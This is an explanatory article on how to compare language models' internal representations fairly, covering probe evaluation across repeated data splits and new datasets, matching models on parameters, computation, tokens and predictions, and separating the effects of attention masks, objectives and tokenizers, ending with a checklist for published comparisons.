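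Their experiments showed larger benefits. For ridge regression, a linear method similar to a simple probe, 20 repeated divisions reduced the noise from the choice of test items as much as a single test set 4.1 times as large would have. For some other methods on real data, the factor was about 11. Retraining on one fixed division can't reduce this noise, because every run uses the same test items. If a linear probe always converges to the same solution, new seeds don't change the result. Probes take little compute to train, so repeated divisions are much more practical for them than for fine-tuning.

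Eve and colleagues also compared two encoders, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, after fine-tuning them on 3,000 online reviews to predict the star rating. BERT had a slightly higher average accuracy, but a single division of the data put it ahead in only 24 per cent of cases, and 20 divisions did so in 56 per cent. XLM-RoBERTa usually won by a small margin, but it sometimes failed to learn the task, which pulled down its average. Which model was better therefore depended on whether they were compared on a typical run or on the average over all runs.

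### New words, domains and datasets

All random splits of a dataset share its peculiarities, so researchers have to change the test data in other ways to find out whether a probe relies on those peculiarities.

| What is new in the test data | Example for a part-of-speech probe | Shortcut that the test exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | other articles from the same newspaper | memorised sentences |
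| Words | "kiosk", if it never occurs in the training data | memorised pairs of words and labels |
| Domain | chat messages after training on news | cues tied to topic or style, such as capital letters for names |
| The whole dataset | texts that another team collected and labelled | peculiarities of one team's selection or labelling |

Testing on new words is closely related to the control task. A probe cannot learn a random label for a word missing from its training data, so control-task accuracy on such words falls to chance. If a part-of-speech probe still does well on them, it must be using something other than memorised labels.

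Some probes generalise well. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports that probes trained on one type of grammatical error also detected other types, including in other datasets. Accuracy was higher when the probes were tested on the type they were trained on, by an average of 14.0 per cent at the word that reveals the error and 6.6 per cent at the end of the sentence. Testing only on that type would therefore have overestimated how well the probes detect errors in general.

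The probes for language learners' proficiency did much worse. On texts from the same collections as the training data, their average agreement with the human ratings was 0.587, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On other collections it fell to 0.379, and the probes' lead over a baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The baseline therefore also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336, so about half of the probes' loss came from a harder test. The other half was a lead they had only on the training collections. The paper suggests that the probes had learned cues such as language and topic, which correlated with proficiency in those collections. One model's lead over another could disappear in the same way.

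A probe can fail on new data even when the model has a general representation of the property. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) describes linear probes trained on vectors from Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements in several kinds of text. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of text it was trained on, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on one special kind of lying scored only about 0.28 on ordinary factual statements, so it tended to rank true and false statements the wrong way round. But a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so the vectors did contain a general direction that a probe trained on a single kind of text could miss.

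How well a probe transfers between datasets can also depend on the layer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes probes for the direction of cause and effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another performed close to chance up to layer 16 and best at layer 24. Comparing two models only at layer 16 could therefore miss a real difference in transfer.

If researchers choose the layer by its score on the new dataset, that dataset is no longer held out, and the selection bias returns. They need to fix the readout, the layer and the probe's settings beforehand, using only training and development data, and give both models the same amount of search. Eve and colleagues likewise say that when data is repeatedly split, any tuning must use only the training part.

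A difference that holds up in all these tests still has no established cause. Suppose a probe on BERT beats the same probe on GPT by three points on the original data and on five new datasets. The lead is then unlikely to depend on the peculiarities of one dataset. But the confounds between BERT and GPT come from how the models were built and trained, so new test sentences remove none of them. The pattern across datasets can still provide a clue. If BERT led only on encyclopedia articles, its training on Wikipedia would be the first explanation to consider. A lead of the same size on every dataset would make that explanation less likely, but it would not separate the effect of the attention mask from that of the pre-training objective.

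## Why equal size does not isolate one design feature

Larger language models usually score higher than smaller ones, so when two models differ in both size and design, size is the first explanation to consider for a difference in their scores. Choosing models of equal size removes that explanation, but some researchers match sizes only loosely. Nagaraj and colleagues chose Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M as models of "comparable parameter scale" to isolate the effect of using attention rather than a recurrent state, although Mamba-130M has almost twice as many parameters.

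Even an exact match leaves open where the parameters are, how much computation they do and how many predictions the model learned from.

### What a parameter count includes

A language model stores one vector for each item in its vocabulary. The smaller BERT has 30,522 items and the smallest GPT-2 has 50,257, as Lialin and colleagues list them, and both use vectors of 768 numbers. These token embeddings take up

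30,522 × 768 ≈ 23.4 million parameters in BERT and 50,257 × 768 ≈ 38.6 million in GPT-2.

BERT has about 110 million parameters and GPT-2 about 124 million. Without their vocabulary embeddings, they have roughly 87 and 85 million, so nearly all of the difference in size comes from the vocabulary. One GPT-2 layer has about 7 million parameters, so a researcher who cut GPT-2 down to BERT's total would have to remove two of its twelve layers. That would match the totals but make the networks less alike.

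Total size can also understate how much two models differ in size outside their embeddings. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how models represent numbers, includes a transformer with 320 million parameters and an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, with 232 million. The LSTM has 73 per cent as many parameters as the transformer in total, but only 53 per cent as many outside the embeddings, because each model's embeddings contain 131 million. The study's Mamba-2 model nearly equals the transformer on both counts, but it has 28 layers instead of 12.

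Models with the same number of parameters can also do different amounts of computation. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. Its smallest version has 12 million parameters, about a ninth as many as the smaller BERT, but both pass each token through twelve layers of the same width and do a similar amount of computation. An ALBERT model with as many parameters as BERT would do many times more computation than BERT. In an encoder-decoder, each token passes through either the encoder or the decoder, so the model does about half as much computation per token as a decoder-only model with the same number of parameters.

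Keeping the total parameter count fixed also means that no component can change size alone. In some recurrent models, the output gate can take up a third of a layer's parameters. Allen-Zhu replaced it with a smaller version and gave the freed parameters to the rest of the layer, so any improvement could come from the new gate or from the parameters added elsewhere. Leaving the rest of the layer unchanged would have avoided this ambiguity, but the models would then have differed in size.

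### Parameters, computation, tokens and predictions

A common approximation for the computation needed to train a model with one stack of layers is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings and D the number of training tokens. For an encoder-decoder with two equal stacks, N/2 replaces N. The number of predictions that the model learns from is

P = s × D,

where s is the share of tokens that count towards the loss. It is close to 1 for CLM and equals the masking rate for MLM. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens, the CLM loss therefore covered about 100 billion predictions, and the MLM loss at a masking rate of 40 per cent covered 40 billion. For the encoder-decoders of Zhang and colleagues, which predict the second half of each text from the first, s is 0.5.

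The table applies these formulas to a decoder with one billion parameters and to models that researchers might compare with it.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Computation | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, CLM | 1 billion | 100 billion | 1 | 100 billion |
| Encoder, MLM at 40%, equal tokens | 1 billion | 100 billion | 1 | 40 billion |
| Encoder, MLM at 40%, equal predictions | 1 billion | 250 billion | 2.5 | 100 billion |
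| Encoder-decoder, equal parameters and tokens | 1 billion | 100 billion | 0.5 | 50 billion |
| Encoder-decoder, equal computation and tokens | 2 billion | 100 billion | 1 | 50 billion |
| Encoder-decoder, equal parameters and predictions | 1 billion | 200 billion | 1 | 100 billion |

None of the alternatives matches the decoder in all four columns. An encoder with 0.4 billion parameters could match the decoder's computation and predictions, but not its size. Raising the masking rate to 100 per cent would equalise the predictions, but would leave the encoder with no text to predict from. The encoder-decoder in the last row matches the decoder on everything except text, because it has been trained on twice as much. Final loss is a fifth quantity, which researchers can't set in advance. They can match it only by stopping training, or picking a saved checkpoint, when the two models happen to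 have the same loss.

Which quantity to equalise depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Held equal | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Which design is better for a given amount of memory? |
| Training computation | Which is better for a given training budget? |
| Tokens | Which gets more out of a given amount of text? |
| Predictions | Which gets more out of each prediction? |
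| Final loss | Do models that predict equally well still differ in other ways? |

Matching models by parameter count can favour a different design from matching them by computation. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) matches computation, so it compares encoder-decoders of 11 billion parameters with decoders of 4.8 billion. The match is approximate, because the extra attention step between encoder and decoder means the encoder-decoders need about 10 per cent more computation to run. *UL2* (2022) also gives encoder-decoders about twice as many parameters, and reports that the best ordinary decoder did about 10 per cent worse than the T5 baseline. It recommends encoder-decoders only where storage is no concern, and a decoder with a prefix mask where the number of parameters is limited.

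Zhang and colleagues consider it arguably unfair to give one architecture twice the parameters, so they reported comparisons at equal size and at equal computation. The decoders' lead at equal size almost disappeared at equal computation. The ranking at equal computation also changed with the budget. Across checkpoints from throughout training, the encoder-decoders were slightly ahead at small budgets and the decoders at large ones.

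### What a causal claim compares

A causal claim about a design feature is a claim about two models that are alike in all but that feature. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, use the standard notation of potential outcomes. Applied to a whole model, Y₁ is the outcome with the feature, such as a probe's accuracy, and Y₀ is the outcome that the same model would have had without it. The causal effect is

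Y₁ − Y₀.

Each model has only one of the two outcomes, because its developers trained it either with the feature or without it. Researchers therefore estimate the average difference, E[Y₁ − Y₀], over many cases. When the feature belongs to the whole model, each case is a pre-training run.

"Alike in all but that feature" covers whatever the researchers could have chosen independently of the feature, such as the training text. It doesn't cover the feature's own consequences. Loss is one of these. If a new design helps a model predict text better, and better prediction goes along with more readable grammar in the vectors, then

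total effect = effect through the loss + effect by other routes.

In an invented example, design A reaches a loss of 2.8 and design B a loss of 3.0 after the same amount of training, and a probe scores 5 points higher on A. If each reduction of 0.1 in loss raises the probe's score by 2 points, better prediction accounts for 4 of the 5 points. A researcher who compares B with an earlier checkpoint of A, from when A's loss was still 3.0, will find a difference of 1 point. That is the correct difference between models that predict equally well, but it greatly understates the 5 points a developer would gain by choosing A.

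Matching on loss also creates new differences, because A has now trained for fewer steps than B. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models kept improving on other tasks after their pre-training loss had levelled off, and that larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. Models can also reach similar losses through very different courses of training. In three runs in *Learning to Read Out* (2026), validation losses were as much as 2.08 nats apart after 268 million tokens (a nat is the unit of a loss calculated with natural logarithms), but they ended close together. The paper warns that models with similar final losses may still differ.

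Computation is harder to classify because an encoder-decoder's structure reduces the amount needed per token. Researchers can reasonably treat this reduction as part of the design's effect or as an imbalance to correct. The two choices lead to different experiments, so researchers should state which they made when they report "the effect of architecture."

### The grid of masks and objectives

To separate the effects of attention mask and objective, researchers need models that combine the two differently from BERT and GPT.

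| | Next-token prediction | Masked prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | GPT | possible but unusual |
| Bidirectional mask | leaks the answer | BERT |

The lower left combination fails in its ordinary form. The model has to predict "flooded" from the vector at "bank", but that vector can already contain information from "flooded", so the model can reach a loss near zero by copying the word.

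The encoders of Ewer and colleagues avoid the leak by recomputing every vector for each new token. A text of T tokens then requires computing T(T + 1)/2 positions instead of T, which is 15 instead of 5 for the example and 500,500 instead of 1,000 for a text of 1,000 tokens. So this cell of the grid isn't strictly empty, but a model in it can't match the others in both text and computation. Prefix language modelling is a compromise between the two masks.

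Masked prediction does not have this problem under a causal mask. In *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training*, Artetxe, Du and colleagues (2022) removed the hidden tokens from the text and put mask symbols at the end, marked with the tokens' original positions. If the hidden word is "bank", the model receives "The flooded last night" followed by a mask symbol for position 2. At that symbol, the model can use the words from both sides of the gap, while the vector at "flooded" still depends only on "The" and "flooded".

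They trained models for the three usable cells on 100 billion tokens each. They then fine-tuned the models on six language tasks, once with a causal mask and once with a bidirectional mask. The table shows average accuracy.

| Objective and mask in pre-training | 125M, causal fine-tuning | 125M, bidirectional fine-tuning | 355M, causal fine-tuning | 355M, bidirectional fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
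| Next token, causal | 83.6 | 75.9 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| Masked, causal | 82.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| Masked, bidirectional | 79.6 | 84.4 | 81.0 | 88.0 |

When each model uses its better fine-tuning mask, the BERT-like model scores 2.2 points higher than the GPT-like one at the larger size. The middle row separates the effects of the objective and the mask. Starting from the GPT-like model, changing only the objective lowers the score by 0.6 points, and then changing only the mask raises it by 2.8. At the smaller size, the changes are −0.4 and +1.2 points. BERT's fine-tuning advantage therefore seems to come from its mask rather than from predicting hidden words.

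The second step is better isolated, because both masked models learned from the same text and the same number of predictions. The first step also reduces the number of predictions from about 100 billion to 15 billion, because the masking rate was 15 per cent. Artetxe and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance. They trained only one model per combination, so a step of half a point could easily be chance. Because the fourth cell is missing, the results don't show whether a bidirectional mask would help a next-token model as much.

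The effect of the pre-training objective in the table also depends heavily on the mask used in fine-tuning. At the larger size, switching from next-token to masked prediction lowers the score by 0.6 points with causal fine-tuning but raises it by 8.0 with bidirectional fine-tuning. The gain is large because the next-token model performs poorly with a mask it has never had. This makes it more likely that the change of mask at fine-tuning held back the causal models of Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues. Artetxe and colleagues found that this change still lowered the score of a next-token model with 6.7 billion parameters by 8.3 points.

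Changing only the mask can also change how much a model has to learn, even when the objective keeps the same name. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) considers models that can fill in the tokens of a text in any order. Under a bidirectional mask, the order in which the visible tokens arrived doesn't matter, and a text of n tokens gives n·2ⁿ⁻¹ probabilities to model. Under a causal mask the order does matter, which makes the task harder because there are about e·n! probabilities to model. For five tokens, the counts are 80 with the bidirectional mask and about 325 with the causal mask.

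### Interactions and separate tuning

A model's features can interact, so the measured effect of changing one can depend on the order in which researchers make the changes. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) changes a diffusion model's features step by step and, after each change, reports the computation it needs as a multiple of what a causal model needs. One step replaces a single stack with an encoder-decoder in models that generate text a block at a time.

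| Tokens per block | Single stack | Encoder-decoder | Difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 1.8 | 19% |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 22% |

The encoder-decoder's benefit grows with block size when measured as an absolute difference, but it is nearly constant as a percentage. Whether architecture and block size interact therefore depends on which measure is used, and anyone claiming that they do should specify it. The paper shows that the encoder-decoder helps models that already generate in blocks. The researchers might have found a different gain if they had introduced the encoder-decoder before block generation.

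The learning rate interacts with almost everything, so researchers have to decide whether to keep it the same or choose it separately for each design. If s stands for the training settings, the two comparisons are

same settings: Y₁(s) − Y₀(s)

separately tuned: best Y₁ over all s − best Y₀ over all s.

Training two designs with the same settings changes only one thing, but it can favour whichever design the settings suit. Tuning each design separately compares them at their best and is usually more useful, provided that both get the same amount of search. Allen-Zhu tuned every architecture separately in the 64-model comparison. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report a single pre-training learning rate, 0.0005, for both objectives, chosen in trials on a tenth of the data. Artetxe and colleagues based the settings for all their variants on those of GPT-3, a causal next-token model. Their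 BERT-like models still did best in fine-tuning, so the choice of settings probably doesn't explain that lead, though it may have reduced it.

### Two designs that come closer

Some experiments come much closer to isolating a single difference. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes 18 small models, with one transformer, one Mamba model and one RWKV model for each of six seeds. Models with the same seed shared a tokenizer and received the same sequences at the same steps, which controls for the text and its order. The six seeds also give an idea of chance variation. However, the models still range from 130 to 169 million parameters, and their architectures differ in many ways at once.

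A tokenizer is easier to swap than attention. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models with the same architecture, collection of text and training schedule, but each with a different existing tokenizer. They also aligned the random starting weights by merging all the vocabularies into one list, drawing one starting vector for each item, and giving every model the vectors for its own items, so two models whose vocabularies both contain "bank" start with the same vector for it.

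The models in this design deliberately differ in total size. Each has about a billion parameters outside its embeddings, but the vocabularies range from 259 items, in a tokenizer that works on single bytes, to about 256,000. With vectors of 2,048 numbers and separate input and output tables, the embeddings add about 1 million parameters for the smallest vocabulary and 1 billion for the largest. To equalise the totals, the researchers would have had to give the models different layers, which they wanted to avoid.

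The models also trained on the same number of tokens, about 105 billion, and therefore on different amounts of text, from 100 to 477 gigabytes. Altıntaş and colleagues preferred this to training some models for more steps than others, but they checked their choice by retraining four models on the same text. Their main test is of robustness. They take simple questions that most of the models answer correctly, introduce changes such as typing errors or missing accents, and calculate the share of its accuracy that each model loses.

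| Tokenizer | Accuracy lost, equal tokens | Accuracy lost, equal text | Tokens needed for equal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 22% | 24% | 170 billion |
| Llama-3.2 | 26% | 23% | 105 billion |
| Gemma-2 | 26% | 24% | 100 billion |
| Qwen-3 | 26% | 25% | 115 billion |

Altıntaş and colleagues call the two sets of results highly consistent. The averages are close, but Comma's 4-point lead has disappeared. The Llama model's result moved by 3 points, even though it was trained on the same text and the same number of tokens both times, with only slight differences in order. Three models with the Llama tokenizer and different starting weights lost between 24 and 27 per cent. Since 13 of the 14 tokenizers fall between 22 and 27 per cent, most of the ranking could be chance.

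TokenMonster's 17 per cent is the exception, too far from the others to dismiss in this way. But TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on the unchanged questions, 76 per cent against an average of 84. Multiplying the averages suggests that it answered roughly 63 per cent of the changed questions correctly, about the same as the Llama model. Its tokenizer seems to make a model's answers more consistent but not more accurate.

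Tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, in the algorithm that builds the vocabulary, in the text it was built from and in how they treat numbers, spaces and accents. Altıntaş and colleagues say that they generally can't separate the effects of these differences by comparing their models. One effect, however, can be traced to a single feature. When text contained decorative Unicode letters, the models lost 53 per cent of their accuracy on average, but the model with the XGLM tokenizer lost only 11 per cent, because that tokenizer converts such letters to plain ones before the model receives them.

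Lesci and colleagues isolated one property of a tokenizer without training a second model. They asked how much more probability a model assigns to the characters "hello" when they form a single vocabulary item than when the tokenizer splits them into "he" and "llo". Comparing all vocabulary items with strings outside the vocabulary would be misleading, because vocabularies contain the more frequent strings. They therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares items just inside the vocabulary's cutoff with strings that just missed it.

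1. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a vocabulary, starts from single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. Each new piece therefore has a rank.
2. The researchers put the first 32,000 pieces in the vocabulary, but let the algorithm run on, so that they also know which pieces would have come next.
3. They train a language model with this vocabulary.
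4. For pieces in a window of 5,000 around the cutoff, they calculate the average log-probability that the model gives to the piece's characters. If a piece just missed the cutoff, they add up the log-probabilities of its parts.
5. They fit the equation Y = f(rank) + ψW, where f is a straight line and W is 1 for pieces in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest. The jump at the cutoff, ψ, is the estimated effect.

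The pieces ranked 31,990 and 32,010 are about equally frequent, and the developers picked the round number 32,000 without regard to either. The method's main assumption is that only inclusion in the vocabulary changes at this cutoff. If that holds, log-probabilities would otherwise vary smoothly across the cutoff, so any jump there must come from inclusion.

In a model with 57 million parameters outside its embeddings, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the cutoff and −10.60 just outside. Inclusion therefore raised the log-probability of the same characters by 2.88 nats, making them almost 18 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the effect was about 1 nat, a factor of 2.7. It was stable for windows of at least 1,000 pieces on each side. A perfect model would show no effect, since the probability of a text shouldn't depend on how it is split into pieces.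 After an initial drop, however, the effect grew during training.

This design is strong because both groups of pieces are in the same network, so differences in size, architecture, training text, seed or learning rate can't explain the jump. For the same reason, the design can't be used to study most of the features that interest researchers who compare representations. An attention mask or an objective applies to the whole model, so no cutoff separates treated words from untreated ones. The estimate also applies only to pieces near rank 32,000 in fairly small English models, and it concerns output probabilities, not the vectors.

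### When a bundled comparison is enough

Many people read these comparisons to choose a model and don't need to know why it did better. Someone picking an encoder for a search engine, for example, wants to know which available model finds the right passages, whether its lead comes from its mask, its objective or better text. For them, comparing finished models on their own kind of data is the right experiment, and removing the confounds would make it less useful. Altıntaş and colleagues make this argument for using existing tokenizers, since developers usually adopt a tokenizer whole.

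The same argument applies to the paired encoders and decoders. Next-token prediction with full attention isn't practical, so developers nearly always choose the mask and the objective together. Comparing the Ettin pairs is a good way to measure the combined effect, which is the one developers will get.

The reply fails when the conclusion extends beyond the models compared. A developer who wants to build a better encoder needs to know which feature to copy. If BERT's advantage in fine-tuning comes from its attention mask, as the results of Artetxe and colleagues suggest, then a new objective with the same mask may keep the advantage, while the old objective with a causal mask will lose it. Claims such as "masked models encode more grammar" also need causal evidence, because they cover future models as well as existing ones.

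### A checklist for published comparisons

- How many parameters does each model have outside its embeddings, and how do they divide among its parts?
- How much text, how much computation and how many predictions did each model get? Which of these did the researchers equalise, and does that fit their question?
- What else changed along with the feature, including the attention mask, the masking rate and the tokenizer?
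- Did the researchers match the models on something that the feature itself affects, such as the final loss?
- Did both designs get an equally thorough search for a good learning rate?
- How many times did the researchers pre-train each design, and is the difference larger than the variation between runs?
- Could the readout, the choice of layer or the test data favour one of the models?
- Is the conclusion about the particular models, about a bundle of features or about a single feature, and does the experiment support a claim of that kind?
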